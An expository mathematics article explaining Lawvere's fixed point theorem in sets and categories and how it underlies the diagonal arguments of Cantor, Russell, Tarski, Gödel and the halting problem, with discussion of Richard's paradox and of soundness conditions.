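# Lawvere's fixed point theorem and the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel, Tarski and Turing

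## The diagonal argument and Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere's fixed point theorem is a short result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It concerns maps that list other maps. If such a list contains every map of the relevant kind, then every map from the listed maps' possible values to themselves leaves at least one value unchanged. Equivalently, if some map changes every value, the list must be incomplete. This is the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor published in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Bertrand Russell later used an argument of the same form in his work on sets, as did Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski in logic and Alan Turing in computation.

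The American mathematician F. William Lawvere proposed the theorem as the common source of the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*. He presented the work at the Battelle conference in Seattle in 1968 and published it in 1969. In a commentary for the 2006 reprint, he wrote that his aim had been to "demystify" Gödel's and Tarski's results. He did not cover Turing's argument, but he suggested that experts on recursive functions, the functions that programs can compute, might look for applications in their field. In 2003 the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky restated the theorem with ordinary sets and functions in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, and added Turing's halting problem and about a dozen other cases. He thought too many people, including category theorists, had overlooked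 Lawvere's paper.

### The five results

Cantor's theorem states that no function from a set S to the subsets of S reaches every subset. A set therefore has more subsets than elements, even when it is infinite.

Russell's paradox arises from the assumption that every property determines a set, whose members are exactly the things with that property. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself exactly when it is not, so the assumption is false.

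Gödel's and Tarski's results are about formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms in a fixed language and rules for deriving further statements, and a machine must be able to check whether something is an axiom or a correct use of a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of axioms and uses of rules, and a statement is provable if it has a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves either the statement or its negation for every statement in its language. Provability is relative to a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a statement that one theory cannot prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom.

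The language of arithmetic has terms for numbers but not for sentences. Gödel therefore assigned every formula a natural number, called its Gödel number or code, by a mechanical rule. We write ⌜S⌝ for the code of the sentence S. A formula P(x) about numbers can then express a property of sentences, since P(⌜S⌝) can be read as stating that S has the property.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, states that any consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete. Tarski's theorem states that a theory containing arithmetic is inconsistent if it has a formula True(x) and proves, for every sentence S of its own language, that True(⌜S⌝) holds if and only if S does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) compares this with Russell's paradox, because in each case the most obvious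 principle about a basic notion, truth or set, leads to a contradiction.

For Turing's result, we number all programs so that one program can take another's index as input. The halting problem asks, given an index p and an input n, whether program p eventually stops on input n. No program answers this question correctly in every case. This result is usually attributed to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that his 1936 paper never discusses halting and that he meant his machines to run forever. He proved that no program can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem that is easy to convert into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar halting argument in 1952.

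### The theorem for sets

Let A be a set of names and Y a set of values, and let E be a function that takes two elements of A and returns a value in Y. One can picture E as a square table with a row and a column for each element of A. Row a is the function that sends x to E(a, x). A function from A to Y is representable if it equals some row. A fixed point of a function t from Y to Y is a value y with t(y) = y.

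The theorem for sets, which can be proved in four lines, is that if every function from A to Y is a row of E, then every function t from Y to Y has a fixed point.

1. Given t, define a function d from A to Y by d(x) = t(E(x, x)). This is the diagonal function, which applies t to each entry where a name meets itself.
2. By hypothesis d is a row of the table. Let a be its name, so that E(a, x) = t(E(x, x)) for every x in A.
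3. The equation holds for every x, and a is itself an element of A. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = t(E(a, a)).
4. So the value y = E(a, a) satisfies t(y) = y.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, trace the whole effect to d's two descriptions, one from its definition and one from its row. They also note that the proof is constructive, so anyone who knows the name a can write down the fixed point.

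The contrapositive is that if some t has no fixed point, then no table has every function from A to Y among its rows. The diagonal function made from that t is one of the missing functions. Lawvere remarked that the "famed" diagonal argument is just this contrapositive.

A small table shows the mechanism. Let A be {0, 1, 2}, let Y be {0, 1}, and let t swap 0 and 1, so t has no fixed point.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
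|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 0, 1, 0, and flipping them gives a function with values 1, 0, 1. This function differs from row 0 at x = 0, from row 1 at x = 1 and from row 2 at x = 2. It therefore isn't equal to any of the rows, even though it agrees with row 0 at x = 2.

At least one function must be missing from this table, because there are eight functions from A to {0, 1} and only three rows. The diagonal argument shows how to construct a missing function, and it still works for infinite tables, where simple counting doesn't give an answer. Adding the missing function as a new row 3 doesn't complete the table. The new name also adds a column, so the diagonal gains an entry E(3, 3), and the new flipped diagonal differs from row 3 only in column 3.

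Yanofsky observed that the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal. Suppose the rows have names from a second set B, and a function β from A onto B assigns a row to each column. Define a new function whose value at x is t(E(β(x), x)). Every row b has some column x with β(x) = b, and in that column the new function differs from row b. Altering the diagonal entries is the simplest way to change at least one entry in every row. Yanofsky asked, but did not answer, whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems if their proofs don't need the diagonal.

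### Why sets are too narrow

The theorem for sets is almost useless as a source of fixed points. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, showed that its hypothesis holds if and only if A is nonempty and Y has exactly one element.

If A is empty, the empty function from A to Y has no name, because A has no elements. If A has an element a, then Y has at least the element E(a, a). Suppose Y has two distinct elements, y₀ and y₁. Let t send y₀ to y₁ and everything else to y₀. Then t has no fixed point, so by the theorem some function from A to Y is missing from the table. The table can therefore be complete only if A is nonempty and Y has exactly one element. In that case every row is the only function from A to Y, and the theorem's fixed point is the only element of Y. This is why Abramsky and Zvesper say that for sets one must read the theorem contrapositively.

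The solution is to admit fewer functions. A topologist, for example, might consider only continuous functions, and a logician only those defined by a formula. The hypothesis is then easier to satisfy, because fewer functions need a row. The function t in the argument above may also be excluded, in which case it is no longer a counterexample to the conclusion. Yanofsky used plain sets for teaching purposes, but he conceded that this choice "might be an error" and explained that his positive examples involve sets with extra structure and only the functions that respect it.

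### The theorem in categories

Category theory makes "the functions that count" precise. A category consists of objects and maps between them. A map from X to Y followed by a map from Y to Z gives a composite map from X to Z, and every object has an identity map that changes nothing. Sets with all functions form a category, and so do topological spaces with continuous functions. Objects need not have elements, so category theory expresses everything through maps.

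A terminal object, written 1, has exactly one map to it from each object. In sets, any one-element set is terminal. A point of A is a map from 1 to A, which in sets picks out an element of A. A product A × B is an object with projection maps to A and to B, such that a map into A × B is the same as a pair of maps, one into A and one into B. In particular, there is a diagonal map from A to A × A, which in sets sends x to (x, x). A category has finite products if it has a terminal object and a product for every pair of objects.

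An exponential Yᴬ is the categorical analogue of the set of all functions from A to Y. It comes with an evaluation map from Yᴬ × A to Y, and each map from X × A to Y corresponds to exactly one map from X to Yᴬ. So a table E from A × A to Y corresponds to the map from A to Yᴬ that takes each name to its row. A category with finite products and all exponentials is called cartesian closed, and such categories are the setting named in Lawvere's title.

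An object can have fewer points than elements. Higuchi's example uses sets that carry a symmetry, and its maps are the functions that respect the symmetry. In the set {c, r, s}, the symmetry fixes c and exchanges r and s. The terminal object is a single element fixed by its symmetry, so a map from it to {c, r, s} can only land on c. The set therefore has three elements but only one point. Two different maps from {c, r, s} to {0, 1}, where the symmetry does nothing, can agree at that point. One sends everything to 0, and the other sends c to 0 and both r and s to 1.

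A table can therefore be complete in two senses. The strong sense requires every map from A to Y to equal some row as a map. Lawvere's theorem needs only the weak sense, which requires every map to agree with some row at every point of A, even if the two differ as maps. A table E is weakly point-surjective if for every map f from A to Y there is a point a of A such that E(a, x) = f(x) at every point x of A. The same a must work for every x.

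By Lawvere's theorem, if a category with finite products has a weakly point-surjective map E from A × A to Y, then for every map t from Y to Y there is a point y of Y with t(y) = y.

Let d be the map from A to Y obtained by composing the diagonal map from A to A × A with E and then with t. Its value at a point x is t(E(x, x)). By weak point-surjectivity, there is a point a such that E(a, x) = t(E(x, x)) for every point x. Taking x = a gives E(a, a) = t(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of t.

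The calculation is the same as for sets, but d must now be a map in the category. Any rule defines a function between sets, whereas here d is a map because it is a composite of three maps, which duplicate a name, read the table and apply t. To apply the theorem, one must therefore show that all three belong to the category.

### What the proof uses

Lawvere first proved the theorem for cartesian closed categories, then noted that exponentials are unnecessary because the proof uses only the table E. He doubted that anyone would have found the version with products alone without first thinking of a table as a family of maps. He proved that version by embedding the category in a larger cartesian closed one, a detour he called "somewhat ridiculous" because the direct proof is just as simple.

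Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, found that the proof requires less than finite products. It never uses the projections or the fact that (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) are essentially the same, and any fixed object can take the place of 1. The proof still needs a way to combine two objects into one, with duplication maps that are compatible with the other maps.

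Roberts's example is the category whose objects are countably infinite sets and whose morphisms are finite-to-one functions, which send only finitely many elements to any one value. The projection from A × A to A is not finite-to-one, since infinitely many pairs share a first coordinate, so the usual set of pairs is not a product in the categorical sense. The diagonal argument still works. For any finite-to-one function E from A × A to the natural numbers, the function x ↦ E(x, x) + 1 is also finite-to-one, and it differs from each row x ↦ E(a, x) at x = a.

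The hypothesis can also be weakened in another way, because for a given t the proof uses only the row that represents the diagonal function. Yanofsky noticed that his theorem assumed more than its proof used, and Roberts states a version that assumes only that row. Roberts also showed that Yanofsky gave up less than he feared by leaving out categories. Lawvere's theorem concerns only what happens at points, so one can treat maps that agree at all points as equal. This always gives a category of sets with structure and structure-preserving functions.

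The theorem can fail if "onto" is replaced by "epimorphism", its usual categorical substitute. An epimorphism is a map e from X to Z such that two maps out of Z are equal whenever they agree after e. In sets, the epimorphisms are exactly the onto functions. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, a page in an online wiki on category theory, gives a counterexample in a category of topological spaces and continuous maps. Let A be the natural numbers and Y the circle, so that Yᴬ is the space of infinite sequences of points on the circle. The sequences whose angles are all rational fractions of a full turn and, from some place on, all zero can be put in a countable list, and they come arbitrarily close to every sequence. The list is a map from A to Yᴬ, and it is an epimorphism because two continuous maps that agree on all the listed sequences agree everywhere. But a quarter turn of the circle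 has no fixed point. Giving the nth entry of the nth sequence a quarter turn, for every n, produces a sequence that is not on the list, so the map is not onto.

### A complete table

The hypothesis does hold in some cases where Y is large. In an example Higuchi works through, A and Y are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers, and the maps are the continuous functions. Here a function f from sets to sets is continuous if a number n belongs to f(x) exactly when n belongs to f(u) for some finite subset u of x. Each number in the output thus depends on a finite part of the input, and enlarging the input never removes a number from the output. Taking complements is the obvious function without a fixed point, but it is not one of the maps, because enlarging the empty set to {0} removes 0 from the complement.

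To build the table, we assign a different code number to each pair (u, n), where u is a finite set of numbers and n is a number. A set a of numbers can serve as a list of instructions, where the code of (u, n) means "output n if the input contains u". Let E(a, x) be the output for input x, which is the set of n such that a contains the code of (u, n) for some finite subset u of x. In Higuchi's coding, 14 is the code of (∅, 4) and 98 is the code of ({1, 2}, 7). If a is {14, 98}, then E(a, x) is {4, 7} when x contains both 1 and 2, and {4} otherwise.

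Every continuous f is a row of this table. A continuous function is determined by its values on finite sets, and there are only countably many finite sets of numbers, so a single set can record all those values. Let a be the set of codes of pairs (u, n) with u finite and n in f(u). Then E(a, x) is the union of f(u) over all finite subsets u of x, which equals f(x) by continuity. The function E is continuous in both arguments, and the points of A are its elements, so by Lawvere's theorem every continuous f has a set x with f(x) = x.

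The function that adds 1 to every member of x and then puts in 0 has only one fixed point, the set of all natural numbers. The function that just puts 0 into x has many, because every set that contains 0 is a fixed point. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that there is a unique or smallest one.

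## Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and the halting problem

The diagonal argument starts with a table E, whose entries come from a set of values, and a map t on those values with no fixed point. It produces a row that the table lacks. In Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and the halting problem, the values are 0 and 1, and t swaps them. The three cases differ in what the rows are and in whether anyone had reason to expect the missing row to be in the table.

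### Cantor's theorem

Let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be a list of sets of natural numbers. Let E(m, n) be 1 if n belongs to Sₘ and 0 if it doesn't, so that row m of E shows which numbers belong to Sₘ. Swapping 0 and 1 along the diagonal gives the row of the set D, which contains n exactly when n does not belong to Sₙ. D is not on the list, because for each n, exactly one of D and Sₙ contains n. For example, if Sₘ is the set of numbers below m, then no n belongs to Sₙ, so D is the set of all natural numbers, which is not on the list because every Sₘ is finite.

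The names can be elements of any set S. Let q be a function that assigns a subset q(a) of S to each element a. Put E(a, x) = 1 if x belongs to q(a), and 0 otherwise. The missing row corresponds to the set D of all x in S that do not belong to q(x). If D were q(a) for some a, then a would belong to D exactly when it did not. So no function from S to its subsets has every subset of S as a value. Since S also has a one-element subset {x} for each element x, it has strictly more subsets than elements.

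Cantor's own proof already had this form, with only the map t left implicit. In the translation that Yanofsky reprints, Cantor considers the functions from the interval between 0 and 1 to the values 0 and 1. He supposes that a single function φ(x, z) yields all of them as z varies, then takes a function g(x) that differs from φ(x, x) at every x.

The argument needs an extra precaution for real numbers, where the rows are decimal expansions and the values are the ten digits. As Milewski notes in the blog post *Fixed Points and Diagonal Arguments* (2019), some numbers have two expansions. For example, 0.48 equals 0.47999…, so a new sequence of digits might not be a new number. He therefore excludes expansions that end in repeating 9s and chooses a t that changes every digit but never produces a 9.

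### Russell's paradox

For Russell's paradox, the table records membership. Let A be the universe of sets, and let E(a, x) be 1 if x is a member of a and 0 otherwise. Row a records the members of a. The missing row is 1 at exactly those sets that are not members of themselves, so no set has exactly those sets as its members.

Cantor's theorem in categorical form is about maps from A to 2ᴬ, the object of all functions from A to {0, 1}. If A is the universe of sets, 2ᴬ would have to contain every collection of sets, and a theory of sets need not provide such an object. Russell's argument doesn't require 2ᴬ, and Lawvere used the argument as his example of a case where the table alone is enough. The same calculation works for any binary relation. If E(a, x) is 1 when villager a shaves villager x, the missing row would belong to a barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves.

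In Cantor's case, D is a set of numbers that is not on the list, and there is no contradiction because nothing requires the list to be complete. In naive set theory, the rows are all the sets there are, and the same calculation shows that D is not one of the rows. But unrestricted comprehension, the principle that every property determines a set, implies that D is a set and therefore one of the rows, which is a contradiction.

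Modern set theory gives up that premise. Its axiom of separation provides only subsets of an existing set. Given a set S, let R be the set of all members of S that are not members of themselves. If R were a member of S, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, so R is not a member of S. Every set therefore omits some set, and there is no set of all sets.

If there were a set U of all sets, each subset of U would also be a member of U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could then match each subset with itself, and that Cantor's set D for this matching is Russell's set. Lawvere complained in 2006 that Russell had "re-christened" Cantor's theorem as a paradox. The complaint describes the calculation fairly, but anyone who accepted unrestricted comprehension faced a real contradiction.

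### The halting problem

We can number the programs and let E(e, n) be 1 if program e eventually halts on input n and 0 if it runs forever. A set of numbers is computably enumerable if it is exactly the set of inputs on which some program halts, so the rows of this table are the computably enumerable sets. The missing row is the set D of all n such that program n does not halt on input n, so no program halts on exactly the members of D.

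This is Cantor's theorem applied to a particular list, and it uses no facts about computation. A counting argument would also show that some set is missing from the list, because there are more sets of numbers than programs, but the rest of the proof depends on the diagonal set specifically.

Suppose there were a halting decider, a program H that always halts and outputs E(e, n) on input (e, n). One could then write a program that, on input n, runs H on (n, n), halts if the output is 0, and loops forever if the output is 1. This program would halt on n exactly when program n does not halt on n, which is exactly when n is in D, so D would be computably enumerable. But D is not computably enumerable, so there is no halting decider.

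The application thus also uses the fact that a program can take another program's output and can be written to loop forever. The set of n such that program n halts on n is computably enumerable, because one can run program n on n and stop if it stops, but no program can confirm every case in which program n does not halt on n.

Turing's diagonal argument used a different table. His machines print binary digits, and he called a program circle-free if it prints infinitely many of them. Row n of the table contains the digits that the nth circle-free program prints. As Hamkins and Nenu explain, if a program could recognise circle-free programs, another program could use it to print the flipped diagonal, which is not a row of the table. They add that Turing needed only the weaker assumption that a program can decide whether a given program prints at least n digits, a problem equivalent to the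 halting problem.

### When "undefined" is a value

Yanofsky proved the halting result in one step, with a different map t. His t is a partial function, meaning it may have no value at some inputs. It sends 0 to 1 and has no value at 1. Suppose H is a halting decider, and let g(n) = t(H(n, n)). Then g(n) is 1 if program n does not halt on input n, and has no value otherwise. Since H is a program, some program p computes g. Program p halts on input p exactly when g(p) has a value, which is exactly when H(p, p) = 0. But H(p, p) = 0 means that p does not halt on input p, so H cannot exist.

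This is not quite an instance of the theorem for sets, because row p of H is not equal to g. Row p contains 0s and 1s that show where g has a value, while g itself has 1s and gaps. The map t is also not a total function, because it does not have a value at every input.

Adding a third value ⊥ for "undefined" makes t total, with t(0) = 1, t(1) = ⊥ and t(⊥) = ⊥, since a program that waits for an output that never comes will never produce one. But ⊥ is then a fixed point of t, so the diagonal argument no longer gives a contradiction. The contradiction requires H to be total, so that H(p, p) must be 0 or 1.

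Suppose instead that H is a program that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none, and construct g and p as before. If H(p, p) were 0, program p would halt on p and the answer would be wrong. If it were 1, p would loop and the answer would again be wrong. So H gives no answer, and p runs forever. For every such H, we can therefore construct a program that we know doesn't halt on its own index, but H never gives that answer.

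The value ⊥ also makes a complete table possible. Let U(e, n) be the output of program e on input n, or ⊥ if there is none. Every computable partial function from numbers to numbers is a row of U, and a program can compute U itself by simulating program e. Let t add 1 to every number and leave ⊥ unchanged. The function t(U(n, n)) is computable, so it is some row p of U, and U(p, p) = t(U(p, p)). Since t changes every number, U(p, p) must be ⊥.

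Higuchi shows that a total computable table of 0s and 1s cannot include every total computable function from numbers to {0, 1}, because flipping the entries on its diagonal gives a total computable function that is not in the table. He attributes the contradiction in the halting argument to the total decider, not to the universal program U.

### Whether self-reference is essential

The program in the halting proof receives its own index as input, but Yanofsky's off-diagonal version shows that this isn't necessary. It uses a function β from the columns onto the rows to determine which entry to alter in each column. For example, let β swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on, and let D be the set of all n such that program β(n) does not halt on n. If program e halted on exactly the members of D, then for n = β(e), program e would halt on n exactly when it did not halt on n, a contradiction. A halting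 decider would again make D computably enumerable, because a program can compute β.

Yanofsky used the same freedom in an example from complexity theory, with words of length i against machine number i on a list. He asked whether the off-diagonal version destroys Russell's vicious-circle principle, which forbids defining a thing by reference to a totality that includes it. It doesn't seem to, because the definition of D still refers to every row, including any row that D might be. If program e used a halting decider to halt on exactly the members of D, then on input n it would still compute whether program e halts on n, and do the opposite. The only change is that a row's name no longer has to match the column where the row fails. When β is one-to-one, as here, relabelling the columns restores the diagonal.

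Stephen Yablo's paradox of 1985 is a stronger challenge to the idea that a paradox requires self-reference. It consists of an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all later ones would be untrue. The next sentence would then be untrue, but it would also be true, because all the sentences after it would be untrue. So none of them is true, but this makes the first one true. No sentence refers to itself, even indirectly. In the preprint of his paper, Yanofsky listed this paradox among those he had not yet tried to fit into his scheme.

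### Richard's paradox

Yanofsky thought the best part of the scheme was that it shows "there really are no paradoxes. There are limitations." A contradiction arises only if someone insists that a system contains its missing row. The barber's village, for example, doesn't exist. Yanofsky remarked in the preprint that people find it more disheartening to learn that a collection is not a set. He later took Russell's set more seriously, writing in Nautilus' *The Outer Limits of Reason*, an excerpt from his book of that name, that it is hard to deny the existence of a collection that is simply an idea.

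Richard's paradox is a harder case. Some English phrases describe real numbers between 0 and 1, such as "pi divided by 4". All these phrases can be put in a numbered list. Let E(m, n) be the nth decimal digit of the number that phrase m describes, and let t send 1 to 2 and every other digit to 1. The missing row, t(E(n, n)), gives the digits of a number r that none of the phrases describes. But this English phrase seems to describe r: "the number whose nth digit is 2 if the nth digit of the number described by phrase n is 1, and is 1 otherwise".

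| | Rows | Missing row | What would put it in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | sets on a list | numbers n not in Sₙ | the completeness of the list |
| Russell | all sets | sets that are not members of themselves | unrestricted comprehension |
| Halting | computably enumerable sets | programs that do not halt on their own index | a halting decider |
| Richard | numbers that English phrases describe | the number r | the phrase for r |

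We can give up the assumption that a list is complete, unrestricted comprehension or a halting decider. It's less clear how to give up a phrase we have just written down. In the preprint, Yanofsky wrote, "For reasons that are beyond the author, this paradox remains." In the published version, he adopted Jay Kangel's suggestion that "describes a number" is not a well-defined or computable property of phrases. One of his examples was a phrase that describes 1/4 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and 3/4 if it is false.

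The phrase in that example does describe a number, either 1/4 or 3/4, even if we don't know which, so the example shows less than it seems to. Uncomputability can't explain the paradox either, because the halting table is uncomputable and leads to no paradox. The remaining suggestion is that "describes a number" is not well defined.

The standard reply develops this suggestion by first fixing a language. Tsirelson (2019), in *Can each number be specified by a finite text?*, works through the case of a language that can express addition, multiplication and the property of being a natural number. A real number is definable in this language if some formula is true of it and of no other real number. The numbers √2, e and π are definable. The formulas can be listed, so let xₙ be the number that formula n defines, or 0 if it defines none. The diagonal argument gives a number that differs from every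 xₙ and is therefore not definable in the language.

We have still defined this number, but only by using the expression "the number that formula n defines", which has no equivalent in the language. If it had one, the diagonal number would be definable in the language, and the contradiction would return. The paradox therefore becomes a proof that no definable list contains exactly the definable real numbers, a theorem that Tsirelson credits to Henri Poincaré in 1909. A stronger language can define the first language's list, but it has more definable numbers and a diagonal number of its own.

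On this reply, Yanofsky's claim holds for Richard's paradox too, and the limitation is that the numbers definable in a language cannot be listed in that language. The phrase for r belongs to a richer language than the phrases on the list, so English must be treated as more than one language. Yanofsky discusses a similar division of language into levels as a solution to the liar paradox, but finds it somewhat artificial because people talk about their own sentences all the time without difficulty. He thinks it more reasonable to accept that human language contains contradictions, which would mean that there are paradoxes, at least in English.

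The reply also requires a standpoint outside the chosen language, which is hard to find if that language is that of set theory. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz, in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (2011), explain that set theory has no uniform way to express that a formula defines a given object. They also show that, if the usual axioms are consistent, they have models in which every object, and so every real number, is definable. This does not contradict Cantor's theorem, even though there are only countably many formulas, because the function that matches formulas with the numbers they define does not exist inside such a model. The model therefore contains no table to which the diagonal argument could apply. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, concludes that the popular argument for undefinable real numbers,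 that there are more real numbers than definitions, is not an ordinary proof within set theory.

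## Tarski's and Gödel's theorems in Lawvere's own proof

Lawvere's proofs of Tarski's and Gödel's theorems use a table like the one in Richard's paradox, but its rows are formulas of a formal theory instead of English phrases, and its entries are sentences. The usual proofs use the diagonal lemma, which gives, for every formula P(x), a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to P(⌜G⌝). Yanofsky also proved this lemma first, then applied it to "not true" and "not provable". Lawvere did not use the lemma. He applied his fixed point theorem once, to show that a consistent theory cannot define satisfaction, then derived Tarski's theorem from that result and incompleteness from Tarski's theorem.

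### A category built from a theory

Let T be a theory about individuals, such as numbers. Its category has two basic objects, A for the individuals and 2 for truth values, together with their products. A map from A to 2 is a formula with one free variable, a map from A × A to 2 is a formula with two, and a map from 1 to 2 is a sentence. A map from 1 to A is a closed term, such as 1 + 1, which names an individual. Composition is substitution, so composing the term 1 + 1 with the formula "x is even" gives the sentence "1 + 1 is even".

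Two formulas count as the same map if T proves them equivalent, and two terms count as the same map if T proves them equal. Lawvere suggested calling the resulting category a Lindenbaum category. All provable sentences count as the same map from 1 to 2, which he called *true*, and all sentences with provable negations count as the map *false*. If T is consistent and complete, these are the only maps from 1 to 2. If T is consistent but leaves some sentence S undecided, there are at least four, because S and its negation differ from *true*, from *false* and from each other.

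Negation is a map from 2 to 2, since equivalent sentences have equivalent negations. A fixed point would be a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own negation, from which T could derive a contradiction. So if T is consistent, negation has no fixed point, however many points 2 has. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so 2 has a single point, which negation fixes.

### Satisfaction

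An individual satisfies a formula if the formula is true of it. T defines satisfaction if it has a two-variable formula Sat such that, for every one-variable formula φ(x), there is a closed term c for which T proves

Sat(c, a) ↔ φ(a)

for every closed term a. One can think of c as the code of φ, although the definition only asks that some such c exist. If we use Sat as the table, this condition is exactly weak point-surjectivity. Lawvere's theorem would then give negation a fixed point, so a consistent theory cannot define satisfaction.

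The formula ¬Sat(x, x) has one free variable, so there is a c for which T proves Sat(c, a) ↔ ¬Sat(a, a) for every a. Taking a = c gives Sat(c, c) ↔ ¬Sat(c, c). Yanofsky discusses the same argument in English as Grelling's paradox. An adjective is heterological if it doesn't describe itself (for example, "long" is not long), and the paradox arises when we ask whether "heterological" is heterological.

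The argument uses no arithmetic, but it needs Sat to cover every formula of T's language, including ¬Sat(x, x). Higuchi points out that truth can still be defined for a restricted language or in a stronger one.

The word "weak" matters here because Lawvere's definition of satisfaction only requires agreement at each point, and formulas of arithmetic can agree at every point and still be different maps. An example is the formula "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T", where T is a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. For each particular number, T proves that the number is not such a code, so the formula agrees with x = x at every point. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T cannot prove its own consistency, so T does not prove the formula for all x.

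### Truth and the relation Γ

Truth is a property of sentences, and in this category sentences are maps from 1 to 2, not individuals, so T can describe a sentence as true only through a code. Lawvere could not use a function from sentences to codes, because 0 = 0 and 1 = 1 are the same map but have different codes. He used a relation Γ between closed terms and sentences instead. In the intended case, Γ holds between d and a class of equivalent sentences if d is the code of some sentence in the class, so one class can have many codes.

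Substitution is definable if T has a term Sub(c, x) such that, for every formula φ, there is a c for which Sub(c, a) is a code of φ(a) for every closed term a. Truth is definable if T has a formula True(x) such that T proves True(d) ↔ S whenever d is a code of S.

Suppose truth and substitution are both definable in T, and let Sat(c, x) be True(Sub(c, x)). Given φ, choose c as in the definition of Sub. Then Sub(c, a) is a code of φ(a), so T proves True(Sub(c, a)) ↔ φ(a). Sat therefore defines satisfaction in T, which is impossible if T is consistent. So a consistent theory with definable substitution cannot define truth, which is Tarski's theorem.

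The proof works for any relation Γ between terms and sentences, whether or not it comes from a Gödel numbering, and shows that no Γ makes both substitution and truth definable. Either can be definable alone: substitution is trivially definable if Γ relates every term to every sentence, and truth is trivially definable if Γ relates no term to any sentence.

The proof also doesn't require that a machine can check T's axioms, so we can take T to be the set of all arithmetical sentences that are true of the natural numbers. It follows that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences, which is how *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) states Tarski's theorem.

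Under the usual numberings, the requirement that Sub be a term cannot be met in a language with only 0, 1, addition and multiplication. The terms of that language are polynomials, but the code of φ(n) grows exponentially with n, because the numeral for n is a string of about n symbols. nLab's *incompleteness theorem* avoids the problem by admitting as maps all primitive recursive functions, a large class of computable functions that includes substitution. Higuchi keeps the language of arithmetic and describes the result of a substitution with a formula instead of a term. In Lawvere's proof, Sat(c, x) would then state that some y is the code of the resulting sentence and True(y) holds.

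Another solution is to choose Γ so that substitution is a polynomial. Let the number (c + x)² + c be a code of the sentence obtained by putting x into the formula with the ordinary code c. This number determines c and x. For example, 28 is 5² + 3, so c = 3 and x = 2. Every sentence S is equivalent to one that has such a code, since S is equivalent to the result of putting 0 into "S and x = x". Ordinary arithmetic then satisfies Lawvere's hypothesis as he stated it.

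### Provability and incompleteness

Provability is representable if T has a formula Pr(x) such that, whenever d is a code of S, T proves Pr(d) if and only if T proves S.

Suppose that T is consistent and complete, that substitution is definable and that provability is representable. Let d be a code of S.

1. If T proves S, it also proves Pr(d), so it proves that the two are equivalent.
2. If T does not prove S, it does not prove Pr(d) either. By completeness, T proves the negations of both, so it again proves that the two are equivalent.

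In both cases T proves Pr(d) ↔ S, so Pr is a truth predicate, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. A consistent theory with definable substitution and representable provability is therefore incomplete.

The proof depends on the difference between two uses of "if and only if". For truth, T must prove that True(d) and S are equivalent, even when it cannot decide S. Representability of provability requires only that T prove Pr(d) if and only if it proves S. If T cannot decide S, then Pr(d) must be unprovable, but T need not prove anything about how Pr(d) and S are related. The two requirements coincide in a complete theory because it has no undecided sentences.

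The proof uses the assumption that a machine can check proofs only to show that provability is representable. The theory of all true arithmetical sentences is consistent and complete, and substitution is definable in it, so by Lawvere's result no formula represents provability in that theory. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (Savelyev, 2024) extends both incompleteness theorems to some theories that are not definable in arithmetic. It also uses categories, and it avoids the diagonal lemma.

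Lawvere's proof derives a contradiction from completeness, so it shows only that 2 has points other than *true* and *false*, without identifying an undecidable sentence. Searching through proofs would not identify one either, because no finite search can confirm that a sentence has neither a proof nor a refutation. Gödel's own argument constructs a specific sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability.

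### The soundness assumption

Saitou and Noguchi (2026) wrote computer-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, treating the two directions of representability as separate conditions. The first is that if T proves S, then T proves Pr(⌜S⌝). This holds for the usual provability formula because any actual proof can be verified in arithmetic. The second, which they call Kreisel's condition, is the converse, that if T proves Pr(⌜S⌝), then T proves S.

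The converse corresponds to an assumption called Σ₁-soundness. A Σ₁ sentence asserts, roughly, that some number has a property that a program can check, such as coding a proof of S. T is Σ₁-sound if every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true.

Consistency alone does not guarantee Kreisel's condition for the usual provability formula. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and let T′ be T with the additional axiom "T is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove its own consistency, so T′ is consistent. T′ proves that T has a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that T′ has one too. But T′ does not prove 0 = 1. The usual provability formula for T′ therefore fails Kreisel's condition, and Lawvere's argument does not work with that formula.

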